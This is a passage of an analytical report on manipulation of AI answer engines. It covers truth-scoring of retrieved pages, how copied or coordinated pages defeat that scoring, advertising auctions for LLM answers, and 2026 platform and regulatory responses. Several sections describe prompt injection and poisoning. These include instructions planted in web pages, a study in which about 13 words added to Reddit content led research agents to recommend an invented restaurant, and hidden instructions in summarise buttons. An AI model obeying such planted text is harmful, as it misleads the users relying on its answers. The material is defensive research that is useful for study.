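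The four reliable pages also gave the method an advantage, because they were all paraphrases of one passage and so agreed with one another far more than four separate investigations would. The paper suggests removing near-duplicates before scoring, because the method assumes that pages make mistakes independently. Doing this thoroughly might have merged the four reliable pages into one.

The short, correct page shows the effect of coverage. It averaged 0.039 on Natural Questions and 0.053 on ClashEval, both below the cut-off of 0.06, while the longer reliable pages averaged about 0.1.

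A further test on ClashEval added four pages that contradicted every claim. Under a simple majority rule, these pages scored about 0.93, the truthful pages scored below zero, and only 9.5% of answers were correct. Under TTS, the four pages scored almost exactly zero, so they gained nothing from acting together, and 74.2% of answers were correct. They did lower the truthful pages' average score to 0.03, because half or more of those pages' peers were now useless for comparison. This test used a cut-off of 0.01. At 0.06, the engine would probably have rejected most of the truthful pages too, so a coordinated group may be able to get truthful pages rejected even when its own pages are rejected.

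The only test with real web pages covered 43 questions on which sources conflicted. For each question, planted instructions were added to one inaccurate page. TTS raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9%. The page with planted instructions scored 0.021 on average, while the other inaccurate page scored 0.047, just below the truthful pages' range of 0.049 to 0.065. With so few questions, and about 23% of the labels in doubt, this is weak evidence in either direction. It suggests that TTS may be better at removing planted instructions than plausible errors.

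### When the honest page is alone

Suppose six earbud pages repeat the manufacturer's battery life of 8 hours 40 minutes, and only the hobbyist reports 5 hours 40 minutes. If the seven pages agree about as much as expected on 19 other claims, the hobbyist's score falls no more than the lying seller's did and stays above the cut-off. The score can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only how often a page disagrees with the others, which is once in twenty claims for both.

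The hobbyist's page then reaches the model that writes the answer, but so do six pages with the wrong figure. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 open-weight language models resolve such conflicts. The models preferred information from institutions such as governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from less credible sources was enough to reverse that preference. A measurement that appears only on one personal website has neither institutional backing nor repetition.

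Jiang, Feng and Mehta discuss a similar case, in which one source contradicts ten that agree. They accept that the pages alone give no reason to favour the lone source. The engine would need outside information showing that the hobbyist ran a test and the others didn't.

The result is worse if the other pages are wrong about most of the claims. A page's score is its own informativeness multiplied by the average informativeness of its peers and by the other terms. If the peers are misinformed on average, their average informativeness is negative, which reverses the sign of every score. An honest author would then score higher by contradicting their own measurements.

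Suppose four of seven pages are exact copies of a story that is wrong about 90% of the claims, and the other three are honest, with an informativeness of 0.8. Half the claims are true, as before.

| Page being scored | Score against each copy | Score against each honest page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the false story | 0.50 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| An honest page | −0.32 | 0.32 | −0.11 |

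With a cut-off of 0.06, the engine would keep the four copies and drop the three honest pages. Being identical also raises the copies' scores, because two copies agree with each other more often than two honest pages do. The bloc in the published tests did not succeed in this way because its pages contradicted every claim. A promotional network with a consistent story would support some claims and contradict others, and the score would count its pages' agreement as informative.

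The paper suggests giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources, which would partly help. Suppose one of the three honest pages belongs to a testing laboratory, and agreement with it counts ten times as much as agreement with any other page. The other two honest pages would rise to 0.15 and the copies would fall to −0.16. But the laboratory's own score would stay at −0.11, because the weights apply to a page's peers, not the page itself. The engine would have to exempt the laboratory from the cut-off or exclude its best source.

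TTS can't check new information against other pages. If the hobbyist tests a seventh pair that nobody else has covered, the result won't appear in a draft written from other pages, so it earns no credit and no penalty. It can still enter the final answer if the page's other claims are enough for it to pass. An invented result can get in the same way: a seller could copy twenty well-known facts, add a false one about a product that no other page mentions, and pass. TTS is therefore weakest on subjects with few sources, which are also the easiest for publishers to influence.

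### Counting evidence instead of pages

The assumption of independent mistakes is hard to satisfy when many pages derive from the same source, and AI-written summaries make this more common. A standard formula, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take as a starting point, gives the value of $k$ sources whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$\text{equivalent number of independent sources}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

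The formula assumes normally distributed errors of equal size. Ten independent tests count as ten, ten exact copies count as one, and ten pages whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8.

One option is to tell the language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with puzzles for which they could calculate the exact probability that a statement was true. In each puzzle, two sources gave three reports each, and any single report was right 65% of the time.

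When the three reports from a source had independent errors, the instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, because both models followed it exactly and threw away useful evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 puzzles and became more accurate. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. An engine's operator would therefore need to know how closely its sources depend on one another and how its model responds to the instruction.

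*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a practical test of dependence, which traces each source's support for a claim to its origin, called the source's evidence root. Reposts of one press release share a root, as do pages that only paraphrase one another. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets have different roots. The hobbyist's result and eight summaries of it would therefore count once, and a second person's battery test would count as independent confirmation.

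A language model may recognise that two reports share a source and still fail to account for this when weighing them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes cases in which models combining reports of medical trials treated a second report of the same trial as independent confirmation. The researchers asked about the reports' relationship and the combined evidence in separate calls, so a model could answer the first question correctly and still get the second wrong.

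Dishonest publishers can also hide the relationship. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) studies how a system can stop someone from gaining influence by multiplying reports without adding evidence. It notes that a reader can't be certain of a report's origins from its text alone. Authenticated records of those origins would help, but even they don't show how strongly two reports depend on each other, and the open web has few of them. A promotional network that invents a separate "test" for each of its pages would appear to have many evidence roots.

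Pages can also share an error without copying one another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outputs from the same family of models, or from systems that search the same collection, may contain much less independent information than one would expect from their number. It also finds that a model adopts a false answer more readily when that answer is already plausible to it.

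### Checking a few pages directly

Even pages that never copied one another can agree for the wrong reason. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays and can see how long an essay is without the effort of reading it. If all the students grade by length, their grades agree more on the same essay than on different ones. The scoring rule that keeps people from gaining by always saying "noisy" therefore doesn't keep these students from gaining by grading on length.

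Gao and colleagues proved that the problem affects every rule that relies only on people's reports and must work without knowing the pattern of their evidence in advance. For any such rule, there are situations in which everyone earns more by using an easy-to-get signal than by doing the work. For earbuds, that signal is the manufacturer's specification sheet, which gives a different battery life for each model, so agreement among reviewers who copy it looks informative.

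*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a partial solution by Kong and Schoenebeck, which rewards only agreement that the low-effort signal can't explain. To use it, an engine would have to identify that signal, which it could do for a published specification but probably not for a rumour every reviewer had read.

The alternative that Gao and colleagues recommend is to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluation and give everyone else a fixed reward. Honest work pays if

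$$p\,(R_{\text{honest}}-R_{\text{lazy}})>c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a check, $R$ is the expected reward when a check happens, and $c$ is the cost of doing the work. Suppose a reviewer keeps $1,000 of income if their figure matches a laboratory's. A real test matches 90% of the time and a guess matches 50% of the time, so testing is worth an extra $400 if the engine checks. If testing costs $40, the engine has to check just over 10% of reviews.

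The reviewer's decision doesn't depend on what other reviewers do, so a group can't defeat the rule by agreeing to be lazy. Gao and colleagues also proved that, under a condition that the known peer-prediction methods satisfy, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks required. Wright and others had already used a system with such checks in a large university class for three years and reported that it worked well.

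The obstacle for an engine is the cost of checking claims. Timing the batteries of a few hundred popular earbuds is feasible, but nobody could check a tenth of the claims on the web. An engine would also have to penalize sellers more heavily than reviewers, because sellers profit from the claim itself. If the chance of a check is 10%, a seller who gains $100 from a lie has to lose more than $1,000 when caught to be deterred. A seller might avoid the penalty by moving to a new site.

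Peer prediction is useful when the people or systems being scored have no stake in the answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate and train language models, rewarding an answer for how well it helps another model predict a third model's answer. The designers control the rewards in that setting, but an engine doesn't control what a publisher earns from a sale.

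### Letting advertisers bid

Another group of designs accepts that companies want to influence answers and charges them for it. In MOSAIC, an auction by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, advertisers report how much they value different possible answers. The engine starts from a reference model that tries to serve the user. It generates several candidate answers and picks one at random, with the chance of answer $y$ approaching

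$$P(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\right)$$

as the number of candidates grows. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of giving that answer, and $r_i(y)$ is its value to advertiser $i$. The engine sets $\tau$ to limit how far the advertisers can shift the answer. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, and an advertiser values the one that names its earbuds by 1 unit more. With $\tau=1$, the engine gives that answer 73% of the time. With $\tau=5$, it does so 55% of the time.

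Soumalias and colleagues proved that under their payment rule, advertisers do best by reporting their values truthfully, whatever the others do. This means being truthful about what they want, not about their products. Advertisers also supply short descriptions of themselves, which the paper says should be accurate and easy to verify, but the auction doesn't check them.

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, instead auction places in each segment of an answer, such as a paragraph. The engine retrieves advertisements in the way it would retrieve pages, and the chance of selecting advertisement $i$ is

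$$\frac{b_i\,q_i}{\sum_j b_j\,q_j}$$

where $b_i$ is the bid per click and $q_i$ is the relevance to the question. If one shop bids $2 with a relevance of 0.3 and another bids $1 with a relevance of 0.6, each wins half the time. Raising the first bid to $4 would increase that shop's chance to two-thirds.

To choose a winner, the engine multiplies each shop's bid by its relevance and a random factor, then picks the highest result. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors. In the example, the shop that bids $2 pays about 77 cents per click on average. Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that a shop does best under this rule by bidding its true value.

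The proof assumes that relevance is proportional to how often users click. This could reward false advertising, because a claim of 20 hours of battery life would attract more clicks than an honest 5 hours 40 minutes. A shop that made the false claim would then have a better chance of being selected at the same bid.

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) adds unpaid material, such as Wikipedia pages, to the set the engine retrieves from, and penalises departures from the most relevant selection. A source that never bids therefore has some chance of reaching the answer, but the mechanism doesn't check the facts in paid or unpaid material.

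These auctions could replace some of the covert trade in influence. A small earbud brand that now pays a GEO vendor for planted reviews could bid for a mention instead, and the engine's operator would know who had paid. Readers would know the mention was paid for only if the engine labelled it, which none of these rules guarantees. Some companies would probably buy both, because a planted review looks like independent advice and a labelled advertisement doesn't.

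An auction can't replace the search for honest sources. The hobbyist who ran the battery test has nothing to sell and no reason to bid, so the test can reach the reader only through the unpaid part of the answer. In MOSAIC, a high $\tau$ keeps the result close to the reference answer, so if planted pages have already influenced the reference answer, the auction preserves their influence.

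## What have platforms and governments done?

Manipulation pays for a publisher if

$$(1-p)\,G-p\,L>c$$

where $G$ is the value of the extra visibility, $c$ is the cost of the work, $p$ is the chance that someone stops the trick before it pays off, and $L$ is any further penalty. Several platforms and governments introduced rules in 2026 that change one or more of these quantities. Some of the rules also change what honest publishers can earn.

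### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of search spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls this a clarification, so AI answers now explicitly fall under existing rules. Those rules forbid practices such as hidden text and mass-produced pages that add nothing for readers. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

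$L$ is large for an established company, which could lose its ordinary search traffic along with its AI citations. The penalty matters much less to a vendor who posts through disposable accounts. Since April, Google has also been able to take manual action based on spam reports from the public. This should raise $p$, although companies could also report honest rivals.

It is unclear whether Google has penalised anyone for influencing an AI answer. Google ran a general spam update from 24 to 26 June, according to TechWyse's *Google's June Spam Update Is Complete* (2026). But Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reported that Google had not indicated how it would enforce the part about AI.

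Google's rule against "doorway abuse" could also catch honest small businesses. The rule covers groups of similar pages that target different cities and all funnel visitors to one page, so it doesn't affect the hobbyist with a single page about earbuds. But a plumber who serves twelve towns and makes a nearly identical page for each might break it without misleading anyone.

### Thirteen words in a comment

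Google penalizes websites, but a manipulator can post on a website that belongs to someone else. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied this problem in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), which covers AI agents that run many searches and write a long report. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic, so an attacker doesn't need to guess the user's exact wording.

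The researchers then added a short recommendation to one such page. In one test, they added a sentence praising Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant, to the search extract of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread. The researchers made these changes inside their own software, so nobody else saw the false text.

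Adding about 13 words to a page led the agents to name the invented product or business in 38% to 51% of the runs in which their search returned that page, and in 22% to 37% of all runs. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but it still succeeded in 30% to 53% of the runs that included it. The researchers could not run this test on ChatGPT's or Gemini's research tools without publishing false text on the live web.

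Zhang and colleagues considered three kinds of defence. The simplest is to block all sites with user-written content, which stops the attack on those sites but also removes genuine advice. Blocking lowered the average quality grade only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that such grades don't reflect much of what personal experience adds to a report. That is plausible, but the case against blocking depends more on this argument than on their data.

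A second option is to screen each page before the agent uses it. Standard filters look for text that is hard for a language model to predict, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The planted recommendations were slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so such a filter would tend to remove ordinary posts instead. A language model could judge each page, which would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it screened only user-written pages. The paper gives no accuracy figure for this method, but it may work better than the filters.

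The third option is to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Reports with a planted recommendation closely resembled clean reports on the same questions, more so than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. This is a weak test, since two reports on the same question should be similar anyway. But a live engine wouldn't even have a clean report for comparison, as the researchers did.

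Moderators face the same difficulty. Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can't forbid someone to recommend a restaurant just because the comment might influence a language model. If a moderator deletes the comment, the attacker loses a few minutes' work and perhaps an account, so both $c$ and $L$ are close to zero. Google could demote the thread, but this would punish everyone else who had posted there.

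Reddit says that it has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. This makes bots harder to run in large numbers but does little to stop campaigns that pay real people to post. The moderators of r/biohackers had also described such campaigns.

### When is optimisation just marketing?

Microsoft openly accepts GEO. In February 2026 it rewrote its guidelines for site owners to cover answers from its Copilot assistant as well as Bing search results. Search Engine Journal reports that the new version mentions GEO by name and explains how to become a source for AI answers. Microsoft advises publishers to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put essential information near the top. The hobbyist did much the same with the battery result, and these changes helped human readers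 too.

There is a good case for this approach. A company with a useful product has a legitimate interest in describing it clearly, and customers gain nothing if the engine overlooks it because of a vague title. A ban on all optimisation would mostly restrain honest publishers, since the others would ignore it. Wen and colleagues accept that commercial optimisation often uses accurate content that breaks no rules.

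Google tells site owners that they don't need to write differently for AI, and that fake mentions on other sites are less helpful than they might seem. It recommends first-hand reviews over summaries of what others have said. A hobbyist who spends a month testing earbuds would benefit if Google's systems favour such reviews, but Google publishes no data showing that its systems do this.

Google has also started to let the "preferred sources" that readers choose influence its AI features. This could reward a site that has earned its readers' trust, though it will help little for a site with few readers.

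Google and Microsoft both define abuse partly by its purpose. Google's rule against separate pages for every variation of a question, for instance, depends on the publisher's main aim. Microsoft's section on keyword stuffing now covers "artificially engineered language", including text designed to trigger citations. Yet Microsoft also recommends putting a direct answer at the top of a page, which is designed to be cited too. An honest publisher therefore can't be sure what is allowed, and an engine can't determine the publisher's purpose from the text.

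Planted instructions are an easier case, because an honest page has almost no reason to give orders to a reader's chatbot. In an earlier version of its guidelines, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, Microsoft threatened to demote offenders or remove them from Bing. It has also added protections to Copilot against the hidden instructions in "summarise with AI" buttons, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026). These measures make planted instructions more likely to fail and pose little risk to honest sites.

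### China's campaign and its approved sources

After the broadcast about the invented smart bracelet, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began a campaign against AI misuse, with "AI data poisoning" as a main target. Beijing Youth Daily reports that officials can also use older laws against false advertising, unfair competition and the use of someone's name without permission. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the newspaper that the test is whether the material contains false information, including false praise. An invented ranking can therefore be illegal even if it attacks no competitor.

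This threatens a larger $L$ than a search demotion does, but proof is difficult. A single promotional article may look ordinary, and its role becomes clear only alongside dozens of others. An engine may also repeat a false claim one day and drop it the next. The brand can blame the GEO vendor, the vendor can say it only improved the content, and the platform can say it only collected what was online.

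Some Chinese engines therefore check a page's source before its content. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told the newspaper that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sorts sources into levels. Government sites, central news media and brands' registered websites are among the most trusted. Licensed local and industry news sites come next, and accounts without a news licence are treated as high-risk. Experts from journalism and academia want the government to publish a list of approved sources for AI models.

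Such a system makes it harder to influence answers through cheap accounts, but it treats the hobbyist as high-risk and gives the earbud maker's website the highest trust. The maker's battery figure would therefore probably outrank the measured one. Vendors already pay for articles on local and industry news sites, which are in the middle level, so the rule may make planted content more expensive without removing it, while shutting out honest people who can't pay. The news organisations that support an approved list would also benefit from being on it.

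### A smaller penalty in Europe

Engines tend to favour some sites, so publishers can gain by placing their material on those sites. Google's site reputation policy covers outside material that a site hosts mainly to exploit its own reputation, such as a casino advertisement on a medical website. Google can penalise the offending section in most of the world, but on 30 August 2026, after discussions with the European Commission, it stopped applying these penalties to searches in the European Economic Area. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), the company may instead separate the section from the rest of the site there, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits.

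The change protects honest publishers from losing a whole section to a mistaken judgement. But a manipulator who is caught now loses only the borrowed advantage. Suppose that advantage is worth \$1,000 and the page costs \$100. If the further penalty $L$ is zero, Google has to stop the trick more than 90% of the time to make it unprofitable. If $L$ is \$2,000, just over 30% is enough. The policy concerns search ranking, but Google's AI features use the same ranking systems, so the change probably affects them too.

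European courts may push in the other direction. 404 Media mentions a German ruling that Google can be held liable for what its AI Overviews display. Liability gives the operator of an answer engine a financial reason to look for false claims, whoever planted them.

### Control and notice in the UK

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has focused on Google's power over publishers. On 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers keep their search content out of its generative AI. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to attribute publishers' content clearly and provide figures on how users engage with it in AI features. Google began testing an opt-out control the same month. A site that opts out disappears from AI Overviews and AI Mode but keeps its place in ordinary results, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*.

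Opting out used to mean restricting a site's extracts in ordinary search results too, because Google's AI features followed the same settings. The new control gives publishers more bargaining power, but the CMA's order doesn't require Google to pay them. A publisher who opts out loses all visits from the AI features, and any sellers who stay will supply more of the answer.

A second order, dated 17 June, concerns ranking and takes effect six months later. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to use objective criteria in both AI features and ordinary results, and to treat competitors' services the same as its own. Google must give publishers at least 30 business days' notice of any change they could act on. It must also answer individual appeals against manual actions.

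If Google decided to discount pages with unsupported laboratory figures, advance notice would give fakers about six weeks to find another trick. It would also help honest small sites, which can't afford the services that large brands use to detect changes. According to *The UK digital markets regime in action*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, the CMA's January proposal let Google withhold details if disclosing them would undermine legitimate aims. Whether notice helps fakers or honest sites more will depend on how much detail Google has to give.

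The right of appeal is more clearly useful to a site that Google has wrongly penalised. But it covers only manual actions, and Google also demotes sites automatically. A small site demoted this way can complain about a change in the ranking system but has no equivalent right to an individual answer.

### Who should label an answer?

These platform and competition rules don't help readers tell whether someone paid to influence an answer. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend this principle to AI answers and to make clear that undisclosed commercial influence can count as deceptive marketing. They argue that companies currently gain more from hiding promotion in apparently neutral reviews than from buying labelled advertisements, which pushes honest advertisers to hide their promotion too.

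Their other main concern is concentration. An engine reads only a limited number of pages, so a small change in a page's score can move it into or out of that group and affect many users at once. In a test of 30 questions on seven OpenAI and Gemini models, rewording a question often changed which sites the models cited, and always did for the Gemini models. Some of this may be chance, because engines can retrieve different pages even when the wording stays the same.

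Wen and colleagues add that academic research has overlooked much of what the industry does. Four of the five studies they compared ran offline, and the fifth used live engines but limited them to the researchers' own site. Commercial firms write many versions of a message, place them on outside sites that engines already cite, and adjust them as the answers change. The 2026 experiments with invented topics and fictional brands have since narrowed the gap by using live engines on the open web.

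One proposal would add a panel that explains why the engine chose its sources, and a button that shows evidence from a separate search. Auditors would also put the same questions to several engines daily for two weeks and then weekly, at an estimated cost of \$50 to \$300. These audits would cheaply detect a sudden rise in one brand's mentions, but they couldn't show who caused it.

Wen and colleagues also want engines to label answers that rely on sources with commercial ties. To avoid false alarms, the label would appear only when there is a clear signal, such as a commission link or a sponsored-content tag. I think this would often flag the wrong people. It would flag a reviewer who tests earbuds honestly and earns commission through a tagged link but miss a seller who plants a comment on Reddit without a link, making the seller's claim look more independent than the reviewer's. They suggest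 adding a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a source wrong, which would help the reviewer but wouldn't expose the seller. They also propose demoting sources that hide commercial ties, but an engine would first have to detect those ties.
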